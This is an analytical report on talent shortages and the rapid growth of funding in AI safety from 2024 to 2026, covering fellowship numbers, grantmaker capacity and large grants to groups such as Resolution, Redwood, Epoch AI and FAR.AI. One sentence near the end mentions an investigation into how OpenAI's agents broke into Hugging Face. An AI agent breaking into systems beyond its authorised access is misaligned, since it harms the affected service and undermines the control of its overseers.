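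A 3 percent acceptance rate makes the competition look worse than it is for a person who applies widely. If 10,000 people each apply to six programs, and the programs accept 3 percent of the 60,000 applications, there are 1,800 places, enough for 18 percent of the applicants if nobody takes two. Low rates still mean that staff have little time to read each application. Zurek points out that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well, so programs this selective will reject many people who would have done well.

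MATS says 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. If the same were true of every fellow in 2026, 1,600 to 2,000 people would be starting work in a field that had about 1,100 people in 2025 and had added 700 in three years. Growth that fast is implausible. Some people take several fellowships in a row, and the job counts are too low, but many fellows probably won't find a job in the field. Zurek doubts that most programs do as well as MATS, whose reputation helps its fellows get hired.

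A donor who pays for another hundred ordinary fellowship places may therefore be adding people to a queue. Zurek still favors new programs if they train more senior people or fill a specific gap, such as computer security. Nearly half of the AI companies' jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board called for security skills, but few programs teach them to people entering AI safety.

### The case that generalists are scarcer

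Some people who run training programs think program managers, recruiters, heads of operations, and organizers of courses and fellowships are scarcer than researchers. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two such groups, Kairos and Constellation, that about 2,000 research fellows would complete training in 2026, compared with 300 people training for other work.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for a round of its policy fellowship, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Zurek says many such jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the requirements. She considers senior operations staff especially hard to find. An organization without a head of operations may not be able to grow, because someone has to organize recruitment and build systems that still work when the staff doubles.

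Whether these people are rare depends on what employers require. A finance director or lawyer can come from any industry, but for jobs such as running a fellowship, employers usually want someone who already knows the field and shares its aims. Zurek says employers often have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people without that commitment. Readers of her review objected that environmental, labor and public health movements have decades of experience building organizations, and that AI safety groups could recruit from them. If so, teaching an experienced organizer about AI for six months may cost less than training a recent graduate for six years to become a senior manager.

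Relative pay may not show which people are scarcest, even though employers would be expected to offer more to those they struggle to find. 80,000 Hours says a typical job in what it calls fieldbuilding pays less than a technical one, and METR offered a recruiter about half of what a research engineer could earn in 2024. But AI companies have bid up the pay of engineers much more than that of course organizers, so nonprofits may need to pay engineers more even if organizers are harder to find. A nonprofit that has failed for a year to fill an operations job could test whether low pay is the reason by advertising it at a researcher's salary.

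Research managers, who help researchers plan their work, stay on track and communicate the results, fit both views of the shortage. Zurek argues that a person can be excellent at this without being a great researcher. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS called amplifiers the "low hanging fruit" for people trying to build the field. A good research manager can take over part of a senior researcher's supervision, which might let each team take on one more junior. Someone still has to judge whether the research is worth doing, and MATS considers that judgment the hardest skill to teach.

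There is less evidence on leaders and founders. Zurek found no systematic data, but heard of several organizations that had spent a long time looking for a leader. When a researcher reluctantly takes over as director, the post is filled, so an outside count of vacancies would not show the shortage.

### Governance staff

The governance shortage has a different cause. In the MATS interviews, the main gap was people with both policy knowledge and experience inside government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials write a regulation. Much of what they need to know, such as when to raise an issue or how to work with people from another party, is hard to learn from books. MATS therefore recommends placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, where they would also meet future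 colleagues.

Zurek adds that people with both technical and policy skills are scarce. A government that wants to require safety tests needs people who understand both what a test can detect and what the law allows, and few have spent enough time in both fields. Geography and nationality narrow the choice further, so a think tank can't simply hire the best candidate in the world. Work on American policy usually means living in or near Washington, work on EU policy usually means Brussels, and some government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance.

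Zurek counted 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and guesses that several hundred people complete them each year. At least a few fellowships did not fill all their places despite plenty of applications, possibly because too few applicants met the basic requirements. If so, governance, unlike technical research, is short of suitable beginners as well as senior people.

The evidence on governance is the weakest, and Zurek is less certain about this part of the field than about any other. MATS did fewer governance interviews than technical ones. The fullest public account of governance hiring that Zurek found dates from 2023, before most of the current organizations had grown, and some of her newer evidence is unpublished.

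Leaders have long wanted more policy experts but haven't been clear about where they should work. In the 2018 survey, 23 respondents said effective altruism as a whole needed more government and policy experts, more than chose any other skill. Only seven said their own organization did. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether the others wanted these people in government, in outside organizations or in new think tanks. This matters to donors because a grant can pay for a post at a think tank but can't create one in government.

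Experience may also matter less than the interviews suggest. A grantmaker who works on AI governance told Zurek that advocates learn surprisingly little from practice, because policy takes years to have any effect and it is hard to tell who caused it. That grantmaker started this work early in their career, and so had a reason to think experience is overrated. Still, a think tank needs to know which policies reduce risk as well as how agencies work, and these are different kinds of knowledge.

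### Company hiring or a young field

Even without competition from AI companies, the field would have few senior people. If McAleese's counts are roughly right, at least 700 of the 1,100 people who worked on AI safety in 2025 had joined in the previous three years, and more if anyone left. Some brought experience from other careers, but most of the field has had little time to learn to supervise safety research.

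The shortage of managers also predates the boom. In 2018, when leaders were asked what their own organizations would need more of over the next five years, 20 chose managers, 20 chose operations staff, and only 11 chose machine learning experts. This was four years before ChatGPT, and companies weren't yet paying safety researchers anything like today's salaries.

Company hiring worsens the shortage in a way headcounts don't show, because a nonprofit that loses a senior researcher also loses the ability to train the juniors that person supervised. In the example above, with three juniors for each senior, the number of seniors grows by 37.5 percent a year if none leave, 22.5 percent if 15 percent leave for companies each year, and 7.5 percent if 30 percent leave. If nonprofits take only one junior per senior, the number shrinks even when 15 percent leave. Under these assumptions, cutting juniors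 from three per senior to one lowers annual growth by 25 percentage points, while losing 15 percent of seniors a year lowers it by 15 points.

People who leave a nonprofit for a company's safety team still contribute to safety research, and some mentor outsiders. But they can no longer provide the daily supervision that the nonprofit's junior researchers need.

The people describing the shortage also have a stake in it. MATS calls itself a nonprofit "dedicated to solving the talent pipeline bottleneck", and its report on the interviews ends with a request for donations. 80,000 Hours recommends fieldbuilding, which it does itself. Hiring managers may prefer to say that good people don't exist than that they can't afford them. MATS's finding that juniors are plentiful is more believable because MATS mostly trains newcomers and would have found it easier to raise money by claiming the opposite.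 Zurek's review gives this finding less independent support than it seems to, since she relies heavily on MATS and Kidd, as she acknowledges.

MATS didn't report how often organizations lost senior candidates to companies. That figure would do more than further interviews to show whether senior hires are scarce because companies pay more or because too few people are qualified. Funders could ask grantees to record, for every senior search, whether anyone suitable applied, who turned down an offer, where they went and what the new job paid. If most suitable candidates went to companies for three times the pay, higher salaries would bring some of them back. If no one suitable applied at any salary the nonprofit tried, funders would do more good by paying experienced researchers to train others.

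## Grant records from the funding growth of 2024 to 2026

Donors are giving far more despite the shortage of senior people. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion that year, about six times the 2024 figure. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals include training programs as well as research and may leave out much of its governance work.

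### Commitments and yearly spending

A commitment is a promise of money that the grantee may receive and spend over several years, so the commitments made in one year can be much larger than that year's spending. For example, Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch AI is $68 million over three years. Epoch AI lists $22.7 million of general support from Coefficient for October 2026, almost exactly a third of the grant, which suggests that the money arrives in yearly installments.

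Grantees' spending can grow much more slowly than Coefficient's commitments. Suppose grantees spend every grant evenly over three years, starting in the year Coefficient commits it, and that Coefficient committed $168 million in each of the two years before 2024. Grantees would then spend $168 million in 2024, $229 million in 2025 and $506 million in 2026. Spending would triple over that period while commitments grew sixfold. If commitments then stayed at $1 billion a year, spending would not reach that level until 2028.

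Actual spending in 2026 may be even lower. A grant approved in August can pay for at most four months of work that year, and less if the grantee has to hire first. It is too early to tell what most of the 2026 money has bought.

### Growth after price increases

Prices would also have to rise about sixfold to cancel the growth in commitments. The bottom of METR's pay range for researchers rose from $180,000 in May 2024 to $286,000 by mid-2026, but a sixfold rise would have taken it to over $1 million. The price of a one-year H100 rental, which started at about $2.35 an hour, stayed far below the $14 that a sixfold rise would have meant.

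The table divides the growth in commitments, and the growth in spending from the example above, by several possible price increases since 2024.

| Rise in prices | Real growth in commitments | Real growth in spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 40% | 4.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 100% | 3.0-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 200% | 2.0-fold | None |
| 500% | None | Falls by half |

The 40 percent row is close to the rough price index for METR since late 2023, though that index probably overstates the increase. If prices rose 40 percent, a person who gives the same $10,000 every year buys 29 percent less research than before, while all of Coefficient's grantees together can buy more than twice as much. The field has gained purchasing power because a few very large donors gave much more.

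### Other funders

Other funders are growing even faster than Coefficient. The table gives rough estimates of their AI safety grants, based mostly on their own announcements.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
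| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | 2 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | None | $4 million | 1 |

The $400 million figure for Coefficient in 2025 is higher than the $351 million Coefficient reported, probably because it counts public grants from two whole funds and so covers more kinds of work. The 2026 figures are less reliable because Longview's is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess based on $130 million in announced grants. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

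With those cautions, the total rises from about $540 million to $1.8 billion, and Coefficient's share falls from about three quarters to a little over half, so groups that Coefficient won't fund now have more places to apply. Governments add less money. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs with outside partners, has £27 million (about $36 million), less than a quarter of what Coefficient gave to Resolution alone.

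### Resolution's conditional grant

Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is its largest for AI safety so far. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and compute needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers and to shared services that Resolution relies on. Coefficient is the only funder for now, and Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it can show results.

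Coefficient confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation. It approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, wants to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient evidently funds well-known founders quickly when it likes their plans.

The condition on hiring suggests that Coefficient is less sure that Resolution can find enough people. Resolution has not published a staff target or said how long the money should last, so outsiders cannot work out what it expects to pay per researcher. As a rough estimate, if each researcher cost Resolution about $480,000 a year, as at METR, and it divided its money between staff and compute as Redwood did in 2024, the base funding would cover about 130 researcher-years, or 43 researchers for three years. Those 43 researchers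 would equal about 7 percent of the estimated 600 people who did technical safety research in 2025. The conditional $52 million would pay for about 60 more researcher-years.

The condition on compute is there because Resolution wants models to do part of its theoretical work, and nobody knows yet how many tokens that will take. If models turn out to be good at it, Resolution may need much more compute and fewer people, so a fixed budget for either would be wrong.

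These conditions are only moderate evidence about what limits the field, because funders often use them. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, describes milestone conditions on the second half of a grant as an ordinary tool. They protect the funder's money from any kind of failure. Tying money to hiring also gives an organization a reason to accept weaker candidates. Whether Coefficient eventually releases the $52 million, and whether it goes to staff or chips, will be better evidence than the conditions.

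### Redwood Research, Epoch AI and FAR.AI

Of the large grants, Coefficient's grant to Redwood rose most steeply. Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million over two years. A press article, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), describes Redwood as running on a $36 million grant. That figure is most likely one year's share of the same money, since two years at that rate would total $72 million.

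Redwood's first four grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) totaled $9.4 million. The next was $10.7 million over 18 months, according to Open Philanthropy, or about $7.1 million a year. The new rate is about five times that. But large grants have not always led to steady growth at Redwood, which spent only $2.2 million on its own work in 2024, less than a third of the earlier grant's yearly rate.

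Epoch AI's increase is easier to believe. Coefficient says the $68 million is more than double what it gave Epoch in the previous four years, and that Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Epoch lists $11.8 million from Coefficient from April 2025 to September 2026, including its compute grant, or about $7.9 million a year. The new rate is 2.9 times as much. If "capacity" means staff and their equipment, tripling it with slightly less than triple the money implies that Epoch doesn't expect its costs per person to rise much. If it means only the budget, the comparison shows nothing about those costs. Epoch also has consulting income and other donors, which could change the result.

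The Redwood and Epoch grants come without published staff numbers, but *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces growth from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022. Nearly all of the money appears to come from a single three-year grant of $28.7 million, or about $9.6 million a year. Longterm Wiki (2026) copies the grant record from Coefficient.

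The grant comes to about $319,000 per researcher per year if divided among all 30 researchers, or $637,000 if divided among only the 15 new ones. The lower figure is right if the grant replaces the money that paid for the existing staff, and the higher one if that money continues. Both overstate the cost of research, because the grant also helps pay for a policy team, more than 20 fellows a year and a series of workshops. FAR.AI therefore probably pays its researchers much less than METR does, unless other donors cover a large part of their cost.

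Ranking these grants by cost per researcher could easily mislead a donor. An organization with a low cost per researcher may have junior staff, little compute or unreported income, while one with a high cost may be buying tokens to do work that others hire people for.

### Higher salaries and compute budgets

Some of the growth will go into higher pay, which Coefficient encourages along with larger compute budgets. If a group with 20 researchers used a 50 percent increase in its payroll to raise salaries by 25 percent and hire four more researchers, the grant record would show 50 percent growth, but the group would have only 20 percent more researchers.

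The raise does little for the field if Redwood, Resolution, Epoch and FAR.AI are mainly hiring from one another. All four are growing at once, largely with money from the same funder. In the extreme case where safety nonprofits are the only employers of the people they want, and the supply elasticity is 0.5, a sixfold rise in payroll spending would multiply pay by 3.3 and the number of researchers by only 1.8.

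The actual outcome is almost certainly better than that, because company engineers can move into safety work and some grants go to compute. Coefficient can also see every large grantee's budget, so it is well placed to notice whether grantees are bidding for the same candidates. Grants for compute raise prices less, because no safety nonprofit rents enough chips to affect the price.

### The shortage of grantmakers

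Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact. In May 2026, while recruiting grantmakers to find, investigate and recommend projects, it told candidates that each of them would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. It often hired fewer people than planned, and the money then usually went unspent for another year. It had also extended the application deadline because too few people applied.

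Hazell, who had just left Coefficient's governance team for another funder, Astralis Foundation, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full time. He said the estimate took him 20 minutes. If it is roughly right, and funders give the $1.8 billion expected for 2026, each grantmaker will direct an average of $30 million to $60 million. Coefficient's lower figure for a new hire is close to that average.

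A new grantmaker's marginal effect is smaller than the amount of money they direct, because colleagues would have made some of the same grants and unspent money isn't lost. If a year's delay reduces a dollar's value by a fifth, then granting $30 million one year sooner is worth $6 million. That is far more than any likely salary, yet Coefficient doesn't keep raising its offers until it fills its posts. One reason may be that pay is not the obstacle. Coefficient says that it often hires generalists straight from university, but can take on only so many before it needs experienced people to manage them. Research nonprofits describe the same problem with junior researchers.

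#### The objection

A commenter who has sometimes made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that the money had to wait. He named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: METR, the training program MATS, the evaluators Palisade and Apollo, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. That $50 million would take hardly any searching to place, and it is more than a new grantmaker would supposedly give out in the first year. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups like these because they seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

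He offered the list as a quick illustration, and $10 million is a large sum for some of these groups. It is more than METR spent in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research* records two grants from Coefficient to Palisade in 2025, totaling $2.1 million, so another $10 million would be nearly five times that amount. Coefficient had already funded almost all five groups, mostly within the past year, though perhaps not at the level he had in mind.

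Coefficient gave four reasons why a good group might still lack money. The group may want to depend less on Coefficient, but money from other funders is scarcer. More money might let it do useful work that still falls below Coefficient's standard. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't recheck its needs every few months. Or it may be waiting for a review that nobody has time to do.

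#### What remains of it

Two of these reasons have little to do with grantmakers' time. A group that wants more independence needs other donors, however many staff Coefficient has. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the website of a platform that lets funders share the cost of grants, explains that new donors may be slow to appear because each funder would rather let others pay for a popular project and keep its own money for causes that only it supports.

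The argument about standards conflicts somewhat with the claim that money would otherwise sit unspent. Coefficient wrote in September that a grant now is worth more than the same grant in two years, because organizations need time to expand. If a dollar loses a fifth of its value when a grant is delayed by a year, a later project has to be at least a quarter better than one available today to justify the wait. Some surely will be. But a funder that expects to have money left over for lack of staff should accept somewhat weaker projects than one that expects to run out, as long as those projects are easy to assess and do no harm.

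The other two reasons do depend on staff time, and the objection mostly holds for them. A funder that already knows a group well could increase its grant after a short check of its accounts and plans, without a full investigation. Coefficient has since shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. The $352 million it committed in August equals almost 12 years of work for a grantmaker who directs $30 million a year. Some of those grants must have taken months to prepare, but simpler procedures seem to have released more money than a few new hires could have.

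Coefficient's best reply is that the new grantmakers would do different work from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly responds to applications. Coefficient expected them to spend most of their time deciding what is missing, designing an organization to supply it and recruiting a founder, which takes much longer per dollar granted. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders, is an example. But such organizations still need founders and staff, and Coefficient also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

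Accounts from inside the organization differ on how much harm the shortage of grantmakers has done. Favaloro, who worked on its technical grants, agreed that the shortage had held that work back, but when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Hazell, who worked on governance, regularly saw proposals that might have met the standard get rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient later paused its open call for governance proposals, partly to free staff to seek out projects. Hazell had a reason to stress these cases because he was urging people to become grantmakers, including at his new employer, but he also listed the job's drawbacks.

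Only a narrower version of the recruiting appeal's claim is justified. Coefficient has too few grantmakers to find new projects and review small ones, but enough to give more to strong groups it already knows. This distinction will matter more if wealth from AI companies reaches philanthropy on the scale some expect. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projects an extra $40 billion a year for American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since listed its shares. But money that depends on AI share prices could disappear quickly. If 1 percent of the $40 billion went to AI safety, someone would have to find uses for another $400 million a year.

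### Smaller applicants

Small groups describe a very different funding market from the one in which Resolution raised $160 million in six weeks. Lightcone Commons says an average charitable application takes six months or more, and that applicants often have to approach dozens of funders and rewrite their case for each. It is describing charity in general, and it charges a 5 percent fee for its service to fix the problem. Some AI safety funders are much quicker, and Manifund can pay within days. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, offered about $10 million in the autumn of 2026, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. It promised a decision within eight weeks, and perhaps much sooner. Eight weeks is much shorter than the average Lightcone gives, but longer than Resolution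 took to raise a much larger sum.

The shortage of grantmakers is part of the explanation. A funder short of staff rather than money should choose the grants that do the most good per hour of a grantmaker's time, not per dollar, and these are usually large. Suppose a $20 million grant takes 100 hours to investigate, a $100,000 grant takes 10, and each dollar in the small grant does three times as much good. An hour spent on the large grant still does almost seven times as much good as an hour spent on the small one. The funder can then reasonably reject the small proposal, and the rejection is only weak evidence about the proposal's merits.

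Funders differ greatly in grant size. Coefficient's 226 public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, while Manifund's 234 averaged about $26,000. Coefficient is also giving larger grants than before. As of September 2026, most of the grants over $20 million it had ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks were from that year.

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that grassroots groups, which organize the public to demand limits on AI, have received very little money compared with the rest of the field, and that more would help within weeks. Gates adds that groups used to scarcity can become too cautious to act on opportunities. If so, a group's modest budget request is poor evidence of how much it could use. Gates founded such a group, and the organizations wrote most of their own descriptions, so the article is better evidence of what they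 believe they could do with more money than of what they would achieve. Grassroots campaigning is also not research, so a donor who wants to fund research can't infer from these groups' lack of money that alignment labs are short of it too.

In funding research, a small donor's advantage is time, since someone who knows the subject can spend ten hours on a $50,000 proposal that Coefficient would turn down unread. One reader of the exchange over grantmakers suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of its four reasons applied to each group. It would take Coefficient little effort to tell other donors too, and they would no longer have to guess whether a group's funding gap meant weak work, a wish for independence or a long queue.

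### What grant records say about research quality

Grant records list who received how much and when, but not what the researchers found, whether it was right or whether anyone used it. A rising total could mean better research, more research of the same quality, or organizations that have grown faster than their managers can handle.

Funders choose which success stories to tell, so the stories are a selected sample. Hazell repeats one from Berger about MATS, which began as a side project with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The funder first gave it $250,000 in 2019. The grant looks excellent given how much MATS has grown, but a funder that makes hundreds of small bets will have a few such successes even if its judgment is ordinary. Judging the funder would require knowing how its other 2019 bets turned out. Hazell says that many of the most impressive results he knows of are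 too sensitive to publish, and critics cite the funder's early grant to OpenAI as a bet that went wrong.

A new grant can also be wrongly credited with the results of earlier work. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Stan credits the investigation to Coefficient's money. But Greenblatt was already at Redwood in 2025, and much of what qualified him was earlier work, done when the organization was far smaller. The new grant should be judged by what Redwood does in 2027 and 2028 that it could not have done on its old budget.

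Few grantees have said publicly what results to expect. FAR.AI, a partial exception, aims for three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028 and for leading AI companies to adopt safety standards it has influenced by then. It hasn't said what would count as a breakthrough, so the target will be a useful test only if outside researchers agree on a definition before 2028.
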